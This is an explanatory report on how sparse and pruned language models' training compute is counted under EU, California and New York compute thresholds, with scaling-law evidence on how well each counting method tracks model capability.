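If half of a model's weights are zero during training, its total training compute can differ by a factor of two depending on the published guidance used. One proposal counts only operations on nonzero weights, and another counts every operation the chips carry out. The EU's guidelines and California's law on frontier models both use thresholds in total operations, and neither mentions zeros.

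### One training run, three totals

The dense-equivalent count includes skipped operations. The nonzero count includes only operations on nonzero weights. The executed count covers every operation the hardware carries out, including any multiplications by zero.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, with a 2:4 mask that sets half the weights to zero throughout. The six-FLOP rule gives a dense-equivalent count of

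6 × 10 billion × 1 trillion = 6 × 10²² FLOP

Applying the rule to the 5 billion nonzero weights alone gives 3 × 10²² FLOP.

The executed count depends on the software. If the program leaves the zeros in the matrices and runs ordinary kernels, the chips execute all 6 × 10²² operations. If it uses 2:4 kernels for the forward pass and the input gradient, the chips execute half the operations in those two steps. The weight gradient is computed without the weights, so it still takes the full number.

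| Step, in units of 10²² FLOP | Dense-equivalent | Nonzero | Executed, ordinary kernels | Executed, 2:4 kernels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Input gradient | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Weight gradient | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 3 | 6 | 4 |

If the mask fits the 2:4 pattern in only one direction, only the forward pass takes fewer operations, and the executed total is 5 × 10²² FLOP.

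The choice of count can determine whether a model crosses a legal threshold. For a model with 200 billion parameters, half of them masked, trained on 14 trillion tokens, the dense-equivalent count is 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the executed count with 2:4 kernels is 1.1 × 10²⁵. Both exceed the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵, but the nonzero count, 8.4 × 10²⁴, does not. The executed count is 33% above the nonzero count, which is more than the 30% margin that the European Commission allows.

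### Counting only nonzero weights

Erben and colleagues would count 3 × 10²² FLOP for the 10-billion-parameter run. For patterns like 2:4, they "count only the operations involving non-zero parameters". They treat masked weights like the inactive experts of a mixture-of-experts model, reasoning that both kinds of sparsity reduce the cost of training and inference while maintaining the model's capabilities.

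The comparison between masked weights and inactive experts holds only if the hardware skips the masked weights too. Ordinary kernels still multiply by the zeros, so masking half the weights saves no computation, but counting only nonzero weights still halves the operation count.

The same report treats partly frozen models in a way that comes closer to the executed count. In such a model, training changes some weights and leaves the others as they are. Erben and colleagues count six FLOP per token for each trainable weight and four for each frozen one, because the program needs no weight gradient for frozen weights. With 2:4 kernels, a masked weight is the reverse case. It drops out of the forward pass and the input gradient but still takes two FLOP in the weight gradient. Counting each step in this way gives

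(6 × 5 billion + 2 × 5 billion) × 1 trillion = 4 × 10²² FLOP

which is the executed total.

For BitNet, a design with 1-bit weights, they recommend counting the "actual operations performed" and suggest that the factor of 6 in the rule could fall as low as 0.16. That number comes from energy use. A 16-bit multiplication and addition use 7.66 picojoules, about 38 times the 0.20 that BitNet's equivalents use, and 6 divided by 38 is 0.16. But the energy ratio doesn't measure how many operations are performed, and using it conflicts with their advice to count operations equally at every precision.

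### Counting what the hardware carries out

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose counting all the compute a developer uses on the way to the finished system. They note that training often involves multiplying or adding zeros, because of sparsity or dropout, which randomly sets some activations to zero at each step. They would count these operations because the hardware still performs them.

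On ordinary kernels, this gives 6 × 10²² FLOP for the 10-billion-parameter run, twice the nonzero count. Casper and colleagues do not discuss zeros that the hardware skips, but by their reasoning the total with 2:4 kernels would be 4 × 10²². Both proposals therefore exclude skipped multiplications, but this total is still higher than the nonzero count of 3 × 10²² because the two treat the weight gradient differently.

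Casper and colleagues want to limit gaming, since a rule that excludes work that was not strictly necessary gives developers a reason to label more of their work unnecessary. Casper and colleagues would also count abandoned experiments and the operations that chips repeat to save memory. If the program repeated the whole forward pass, their total would rise from 6 × 10²² to 8 × 10²² FLOP on ordinary kernels, or from 4 × 10²² to 5 × 10²² FLOP with 2:4 kernels.

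The executed count has the drawback of depending on the equipment as well as the model. Two developers could train identical models with the same masks and data but report 6 × 10²² and 4 × 10²² FLOP because only the second had 2:4 kernels. Regulators use training compute as a rough indicator of capability, but these two models would be equally capable. The executed count also rises with wasted operations, such as multiplications by the zeros in mostly empty tiles.

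The dense-equivalent count avoids this problem because it requires only the number of parameters and tokens. But it includes operations that no chip performed, and the excess can be very large for mixture-of-experts models. For NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, counting all the parameters instead of only the active ones would multiply the estimated training compute by ten.

### Guidance that leaves the question open

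The Frontier Model Forum's recommendation to treat all operations equally concerns precision, and its brief does not mention zeros or sparsity, so it offers little support for the executed count. The Forum also leaves out recomputation, because repeating operations saves memory without making the model more capable. The same reasoning could exclude multiplications by zero, even when the chip executes them.

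The brief also allows approximations that change the total by less than 5%. Leaving out masked weights is too large a change in the 10-billion-parameter example, where it lowers the executed total by 25% with 2:4 kernels and by 50% with ordinary kernels.

The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, an earlier working draft of the European Commission's guidelines, took the A100's peak from NVIDIA's data sheet and added a footnote that this assumed "no sparsity". It also applied the six-FLOP rule to parameters "active per forward pass". The final guidelines omit the footnote and apply the rule to all parameters, but only for "some dense large language models", so a developer with a masked model has no ready formula.

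As a general principle, the guidelines include any compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. They describe the architecture-based method as an estimate of the operations "performed". Both phrases fit the executed count, excluding repeated operations, better than the nonzero count, but neither is conclusive.

### Masked weights that keep learning

Erben and colleagues have a similar principle, which conflicts with their advice on sparse models. Their first rule is to count all computation that directly contributes to updating the final model's weights. In straight-through training, masked weights keep receiving updates, so if a weight is later unmasked, its value depends partly on the updates it received while masked.

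Even a weight that stays masked affects the result, because the program chooses which weights to keep by comparing their sizes. The whole weight gradient therefore counts under the first rule, which gives 4 × 10²² FLOP instead of 3 × 10²². The difference is 25% of the larger total, so it doesn't qualify for the report's proposed exemption for minor techniques, which together must use less than 20% of training compute.

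If the mask never changes, as in SLoPe, the program doesn't use the gradients for masked weights, so 3 × 10²² FLOP is a fair count of the useful work. A dense kernel still computes those gradients, so the executed count remains 4 × 10²² FLOP.

The nonzero rule can also miss half the operations that the chips execute. Suppose a developer masks a different random half of the weights at every training step and runs ordinary dense kernels. Only half the weights are nonzero at any time, so the nonzero count is 3 × 10²² FLOP, but the chips execute 6 × 10²². Every weight still gets trained, and the finished model can be fully dense.

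Counting operations from nonzero parameters can give too high a total when the zeros are in the activations. In Haziza and colleagues' method, the weights stay dense, so this count gives the full dense-equivalent figure, even though 2:4 kernels could skip half the work in four of the six matrix products in each MLP block, or about a third of the block's arithmetic.

Some methods end with dense steps, which need to be counted separately. If the last sixth of the 10-billion-parameter run is dense, the nonzero total is 3.5 × 10²² FLOP and the executed total with 2:4 kernels is about 4.3 × 10²² FLOP. Someone who looked only at the finished model would see no mask and calculate 6 × 10²² FLOP.

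### The peak for a 2:4 run

Estimates based on chips and training time have to use a peak that matches the count. Under the nonzero rule, this is the dense peak, because a chip executes operations on nonzero weights at no more than that rate. The sparse peak on the data sheet includes operations that the chip skips, which the nonzero rule is meant to leave out. Erben and colleagues write that for fine-grained sparsity, the estimate "needs to substitute the according peak FLOP performance", which readers would probably take to mean the sparse peak.

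Suppose the developer trains the 10-billion-parameter model on H100s with 2:4 kernels, and each chip executes 396 TFLOP/s on average, 40% of its dense 16-bit peak. The 4 × 10²² executed operations then take about 28,000 chip-hours. With the dense peak and then the sparse peak, the hardware method gives

28,000 × 3,600 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10²² FLOP

28,000 × 3,600 × 1,979 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 8 × 10²² FLOP

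The second result exceeds even the dense-equivalent count because it doubles the operations in all three steps, although the weight gradient has no skipped operations to add back.

An annex to the same report instead recommends adjusting the utilization to reflect actual compute usage. Nonzero operations amount to 30% of what the chips could have done at their dense peak, and using 30% in the formula gives the nonzero count of 3 × 10²² FLOP. Using the sparse peak with a utilization of 15% gives the same result. But the developer must already have counted the nonzero operations to know either percentage, so the hardware method no longer provides an independent check.

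As with a dense run, averaging the two estimates can hide the mistake. For estimates of 3 × 10²² and 8 × 10²² FLOP, the harmonic mean is 4.4 × 10²². The geometric mean (the square root of the estimates' product), which Erben and colleagues recommend in their main text, is 4.9 × 10²². Both means are fairly close to the executed count of 4 × 10²², but only because one estimate is below it and the other far above.

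### Models pruned after training

Pruning a finished model does not reduce the compute that went into training it. If the developer trains all 10 billion parameters densely and then removes half of them, the training compute is still 6 × 10²² FLOP. Applying the six-FLOP rule to the 5 billion remaining weights would give only half the correct figure.

Retraining after pruning adds to the executed total. NVIDIA's recipe repeats the original training, which would bring the total to 12 × 10²² FLOP on ordinary kernels, or 10 × 10²² if the second run uses 2:4 kernels for two of its three steps. Shorter retraining adds very little. Sparse-Llama's took at most 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, compared with roughly 7 × 10²³ for Meta's original training.

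Pruning reduces only the compute needed to run the model. The dense version needs about 20 billion FLOP per token, and the pruned version needs 10 billion if the kernels skip the zeros.

The European Commission's guidelines cover this case without mentioning pruning. When a developer builds a model from existing weights, for example by using them as a starting point, the compute that trained those weights counts toward the new model.

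The guidelines treat distillation differently. A developer who trains a model to imitate a larger "parent" model need not count the parent's training compute. A developer who wants a model with 5 billion nonzero weights could therefore prune a larger model and report all its training compute, or train a new sparse model on the larger model's outputs and leave most of that compute out. The compute used to generate training data still counts if the data is not public. Casper and colleagues would count the parent's training compute and call its exclusion the "distillation loophole".

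They make an exception for openly available models, so a company that prunes someone else's free model would not have to count the original training. This could create another loophole, because a developer could release a dense model, prune it and report only the retraining. They suggest that regulators could still count the original training if the same developer had released the model recently, for example in the six months before the new project began.

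### The incentive to declare a model sparse

A developer could lower the reported total under the nonzero rule without reducing the chips' work. Masking 90% of the weights in scattered positions would reduce the count tenfold, even on ordinary kernels. A run with 5 × 10²⁵ dense-equivalent operations would then count as 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the EU's threshold for systemic risk. An executed count would fall only if the hardware did less work.

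The incentive is weaker for 2:4 sparsity, which can at most halve the count. Erben and colleagues estimate that training compute grows four- to fivefold per year, so halving the count would delay crossing a fixed threshold by about half a year. They consider errors of this size minor because thresholds separate models by powers of ten. For a developer just above a threshold, however, halving the count could remove the extra obligations.

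### What an auditor could check

Comparing a developer's two estimates is unlikely to reveal a false claim of sparsity. Erben and colleagues suggest treating a more than tenfold gap between the estimates as evidence of non-compliance, but a false claim of 2:4 sparsity would change the gap by only a factor of two. Cloud companies' records and energy use can help confirm how many chip-hours were used, but not whether the chips skipped zeros.

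An auditor with access to the training system could use a log of the kernels run during a few training steps to see which of the three matrix products used 2:4 kernels and which used dense ones. The auditor could also time the same steps with and without the mask. If the masked version is no faster, the chips may not be skipping any operations, although slow sparse kernels could produce the same result.

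Saved weights would provide further evidence. If many groups of four contain three or four nonzero values, 2:4 hardware could not have processed the matrix in sparse form. For straight-through training, the auditor would also need the masks, because the program's main copy of the weights is dense.

Casper and colleagues would require developers to write an itemized report that an auditor can check. For each activity, developers would describe the purpose, show the calculation and justify any estimates or exemptions. For a sparse run, a useful report would also have to give the sparsity pattern, the kernels used for each of the three products, and the number of dense steps.

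In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills regulating who may audit AI developers, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). One sets criteria for designating independent organizations to verify AI. The other requires a state registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and from that date bars unregistered people from conducting covered audits. These audits assess the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, which could include its records of training compute.

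California's law on frontier models, SB 53, does not require an independent audit. According to a California Assembly bill analysis, to address opposition, lawmakers removed provisions including such a requirement, which would have started in 2030.

### Thresholds in state law

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". The text (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) does not mention zeros, masks or sparse hardware. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer, so pruning a model would not reset it.

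The wording fits the executed count best. A multiplication by zero is still a floating-point operation if a chip performs it, and a skipped multiplication uses no computing power. But a literal reading would also include operations that chips repeat to save memory, which the Frontier Model Forum and the European Commission exclude.

New York's RAISE Act leaves the same question open. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version follows California's law on which models it covers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

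The original New York bill also had a cost threshold of $100 million in training compute. A cost threshold avoids the question of whether to count operations on zeros, because a developer pays for the same chip time either way. Casper and colleagues recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which would trigger the requirements, partly so that one can cover models the other misses.

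By January 1, 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update the state's definition. It must consider how simple the definition is to apply, whether developers can tell before training that it will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify it.

The dense-equivalent count is the simplest and needs only the planned numbers of parameters and tokens. The executed count also requires knowing which kernels the developer will use, but outsiders can calculate an upper limit from chip-hours and the dense peak. The nonzero count is the hardest to verify because it depends on a mask that may change throughout training and that outsiders usually cannot see.

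## Whether sparse models perform like dense ones of the same compute

Laws use training compute as a stand-in for capability, so one way to choose between the dense-equivalent, nonzero and executed counts is by how well each predicts a sparse model's performance. In most experiments, a model with half its weights removed performs better than a dense model half its size but worse than its dense parent, and its performance is usually closer to the parent's. There is less evidence on the 2:4 pattern, and the results are less favorable.

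Much of this evidence comes from scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's loss from quantities such as its number of parameters and training tokens. Researchers fit these formulas to many training runs of small models, then use them to predict the loss of larger ones.

### A scaling law for sparse weights

Frantar, Riquelme and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models*, fitted the first such law for sparse transformers. They trained 48 text models (versions of Google's T5) and 112 image models, with up to 85 million and 42 million nonzero weights respectively. They removed 0%, 50%, 75% or 87.5% of the weights, gradually, over the middle half of each run. Their law has the form

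L = (a(1 − S)^b + c) / N^p + (d / D)^q + e

L is the loss, S the share of weights removed, N the number of nonzero weights and D the amount of training data. The other letters are fitted constants. S appears only in the term for model size, so a given S changes that term by the same proportion for any model size or amount of data. For a given N, a higher S means a lower loss, because the model had more weights before any were removed.

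The law closely predicted the loss of a test model with 2.3 billion parameters that had been pruned by 75%. After pruning, the model still had almost seven times as many nonzero weights as any text model used to fit the law.

The law also gives the size of the dense model that would reach the same loss on the same data. A half-sparse T5 model with N nonzero weights matches the loss of a dense model with 1.59N weights. Its dense parent had 2N weights, so the sparse model performs like a dense model about 80% of the parent's size. The table gives this comparison for each pattern tested on text.

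| Pattern | Weights removed | Matching dense size ÷ nonzero weights | Matching dense size ÷ parent's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 50% | 1.59 | 0.80 |
| 2:4 | 50% | 1.56 | 0.78 |
| 4:8 | 50% | 1.67 | 0.84 |
| Unrestricted | 75% | 2.16 | 0.54 |
| 1:4 | 75% | 1.62 | 0.41 |
| 2:8 | 75% | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| Unrestricted | 87.5% | 2.63 | 0.33 |

The figures for fixed patterns come from fewer runs. Some of the differences must be noise, since 4:8 should not do better than an unrestricted choice of weights.

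The law also gives the training length beyond which a half-sparse model does better than a dense one with the same number of nonzero weights and the same training compute. That length depends heavily on which operations are counted. For text models, it is about three times the compute-optimal length for a dense model if only nonzero operations are counted, and about 70 times if dense-equivalent operations are counted. For image models, the figures are about two and five times.

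### The average number of parameters

*The Journey Matters* (Jin, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simpler law. It keeps the standard formula for dense models but replaces the parameter count with its average over training. For a model that starts dense and ends sparse, this average includes the weights it had early on. Six times the average times the number of tokens equals the nonzero count summed over training steps.

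Their largest experiment shows how this works. They trained a model with 1.14 billion parameters on 144 billion tokens and pruned it to 50% along the way. Three totals are possible:

- With all the original parameters, the run took 9.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP.
- With the weights that were nonzero at each step, it took 6.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which implies an average of about 790 million parameters.
- With only the weights left at the end, it took about 4.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

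A dense model of the average size, trained with the same 6.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, reached a loss of 2.46, compared with 2.44 for the sparse model. (The paper calls these figures perplexity, but they are typical of the loss.) When training ended, the dense model had 1.34 times as many parameters as the sparse one. By this measure, the half-sparse model performed like a dense model about 69% as large as its parent.

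The law also fits 30 smaller runs, with 58 to 468 million starting parameters and up to 80% of the weights removed. Its predictions were off by 0.016 on average, and by 0.03 for models with 60% removed.

Jin and colleagues justify using the average by treating training as a series of short stages. Each stage reduces the loss roughly in proportion to its compute, and therefore to the number of active parameters, so the total reduction depends on the average number. Their own tests of different schedules show that the timing of pruning also matters, although this argument, taken literally, implies that it doesn't. The law therefore describes well-chosen schedules. The best results came from starting to prune after about 25% of the compute and finishing at about 75%. Waiting until 50% to start made the final loss worse, especially at high sparsity.

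The average parameter count also fits the 2023 results only in part. With the schedule that Frantar and colleagues used then, the average was 69% of the parent's size at 50% sparsity, 53% at 75% and 45% at 87.5%. The matching dense sizes were 80%, 54% and 33%. The average is too low at 50% sparsity, about right at 75% and too high at 87.5%.

### Models that are sparse throughout training

If a model is sparse from the first training step, its average parameter count equals its final one, so Jin and colleagues' law predicts that a half-sparse model will perform like a dense model half its parent's size. Two other studies find that it performs much better.

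Frantar, Evci and colleagues (2025), in *Compression Scaling Laws*, trained sparse language models with a straight-through method, which keeps updating the masked weights. Models with 50% of their weights masked matched dense models with 87% of the original parameter count, and models with 75% masked matched dense models with 62% of it.

Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Data Is Scarce*, trained only the nonzero weights. They periodically removed the smallest ones and activated the same number of others at random, starting from zero. Their fitted law implies that, when no training data is repeated, a 50% sparse model matches a dense one with 81% of the full network's parameter count, zeros included. At 75% sparsity, the figure is about 50%.

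One likely reason sparse models outperform small dense ones is that the positions of their zeros also carry information. Training can determine which connections a sparse model keeps, while a small dense model's connections are fixed.

The method of choosing the nonzero weights matters too. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity*, compared ways of training a half-sparse model with 350 million parameters on 2.6 billion tokens. An established method reached a perplexity of 25.75, a fixed mask 22.90, and their method 21.61. Their method introduces newly activated weights gradually, because the usual optimizer otherwise makes their first updates too large. The models had the same number of nonzero weights and the same amount of training data, so neither the nonzero nor the dense-equivalent count can explain the differences.

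Repeated data further weakens the link between compute and performance. Wu and colleagues' law predicts that, with only 1.3 billion distinct tokens, a model with about 60% of its weights removed needs one-eighth of the compute of the best possible dense model to match its performance. They appear to count only nonzero operations. If they counted dense-equivalent operations instead, the sparse model would still need only about a third of the dense model's compute.

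### Results for the 2:4 pattern

Most of these experiments allow zeros anywhere in a row or matrix, which current chips can't exploit. According to the 2023 scaling law, 2:4 sparsity performs almost as well as unrestricted sparsity, but later results are less encouraging.

In a 2025 test with a 100-million-parameter model, Frantar and colleagues found a loss of 3.274 with 2:4 sparsity and 3.223 when the removed weights could be anywhere in a row. A dense model of the same size with 2-bit weights did better than the 2:4 model, with a loss of 3.250. Their law rates a model with 2-bit weights as equivalent to a dense 16-bit model 70% as large, which suggests that the 2:4 model was equivalent to a dense 16-bit model with less than 70% of the original 100 million parameters. This is a rough inference from single runs.

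The GPT-2 results of Hu, Zhu and Chen's S-STE method are lower still relative to the number of nonzero weights. Interpolation between their dense models, assuming all of them trained on the same data, suggests that a dense model with about 550 million parameters would match the sparse one with 774 million. S-STE prunes only the MLP blocks, which leaves about 540 million nonzero weights. For the 350-million-parameter model, the equivalent dense size and the nonzero count are both about 250 million, so in these runs the nonzero count almost exactly matched the size of the equivalent dense model.

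Panferov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for the weakness of 2:4 sparsity in *Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations*. They found that the size of the dense model that a compressed model matches depends on how accurately the compressed format can store random, normally distributed numbers. 2:4 stores them less accurately than unrestricted pruning because it discards nearly twice as much of their energy (the sum of their squares).

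They also found that the effects of sparsity and low precision multiply. In the 2025 study, half-sparse weights were worth 87% of the parent's parameters and 4-bit weights 92%, so the combination should be worth about 80%. This rule was less accurate at 2 bits. *Sparse-BitNet* (2026) likewise reports that models with 1.58-bit weights, which take only three values, lose less accuracy from patterns like 2:4 than 16-bit models do.

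### How well each count predicts performance

The table compares the counts with the measured results for half-sparse models. All figures are shares of the compute for the dense parent on the same data. The "measured" column gives the compute for a dense model that performs as well as the sparse one. The executed count assumes the hardware skips zeros in the forward pass and the input gradient.

| Half-sparse model | Dense-equivalent | Executed | Nonzero at each step | Measured |
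|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruned gradually (Frantar and colleagues, 2023) | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Pruned gradually (Jin and colleagues) | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Sparse throughout (Frantar and colleagues, 2025) | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Sparse throughout (Wu and colleagues) | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.81 |

The dense-equivalent count is 15% to 45% too high in every row, and the error grows with sparsity. In the 2023 results, the count is nearly twice the measured value when 75% of the weights are removed, and three times that value when 87.5% are removed.

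The nonzero count is accurate for Jin and colleagues' schedule, and apparently for S-STE, but it is about 40% too low for the two methods in the table that are sparse throughout. Counting only the weights left at the end would give 0.50 in every row, which is too low for all of them.

The executed count comes fairly close in the table only because of the assumption about hardware. These experiments used masks with unrestricted patterns, so the chips generally multiplied by the zeros, and the executed count was close to the dense-equivalent count.

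For unrestricted sparsity patterns, the evidence therefore favors a count between the nonzero and dense-equivalent counts. The geometric mean of the two is 0.71 of the dense-equivalent count at 50% sparsity and 0.50 at 75%, within about 20% of the results from all four studies. None of the official guidance uses this formula, and for 2:4 sparsity it may give too high a count.

In the 2025 study, a model trained at low precision, with 8-bit weights and activations, performed like one with 86% of the parent's parameters. Removing half the weights had almost the same effect. Either method can at most double the speed of the arithmetic. Yet the European Commission counts an 8-bit operation in full, while the nonzero rule would halve the compute counted for the sparse model. This difference is hard to justify if the aim is to track capability.

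### Pruning a finished model

A model pruned after training also tends to outperform a small dense one. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that pruned OPT and Qwen2.5 models had lower perplexity than dense models with a similar number of remaining parameters. Some of a pruned model's advantage comes from the training of the larger model it was pruned from. *Small LLMs* (2026) accounts for this by using the same total number of training tokens for both approaches. Under that condition, a small model trained from scratch outperformed models pruned by removing whole structures, but not those pruned by removing individual weights.

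These results support including the parent's training compute, though the full total can overstate the benefit. In 2023, Frantar and colleagues pruned fully trained image models with additional training equal to 5.6% of the original. Training a half-sparse model of the same quality from scratch took more than four times as much data as the pruning stage, but only about a quarter as much as the original training and pruning combined. Counting only the pruning stage would therefore greatly understate the pruned model's quality, while counting all the training would overstate it.

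### Limits of scale and of loss

The largest run by Jin and colleagues used 6.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 1/15,000 of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Wu and colleagues checked their law on models with up to 7.68 billion parameters before masking, and Panferov and colleagues used models with at most 200 million. Xiao and colleagues found that the gap between sparse and dense models narrowed as size increased, up to 1 billion parameters. Under the 2023 law, the gap would not narrow with size, so extrapolating to the largest models is risky.

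Small differences in loss can also correspond to large differences in equivalent size. In the dense GPT-2 results, doubling the parameters from 774 million to 1.56 billion lowered the loss by only 0.094. At that rate, the 0.02 gap between Jin and colleagues' sparse and dense models corresponds to about 15% in size. Their sparse model might therefore match a dense one with 80% of its parent's parameters instead of 69%, which would agree with the 2023 law.

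Equal loss does not guarantee equal ability either. Jin and colleagues' two models averaged 42.42% and 42.45% on five tests, but both scored close to chance on two of the tests, so those two could hardly reveal a difference. Harder tests might reveal one, as GSM8K did between Sparse-Llama and Qin's retrained model, which had similar perplexity.
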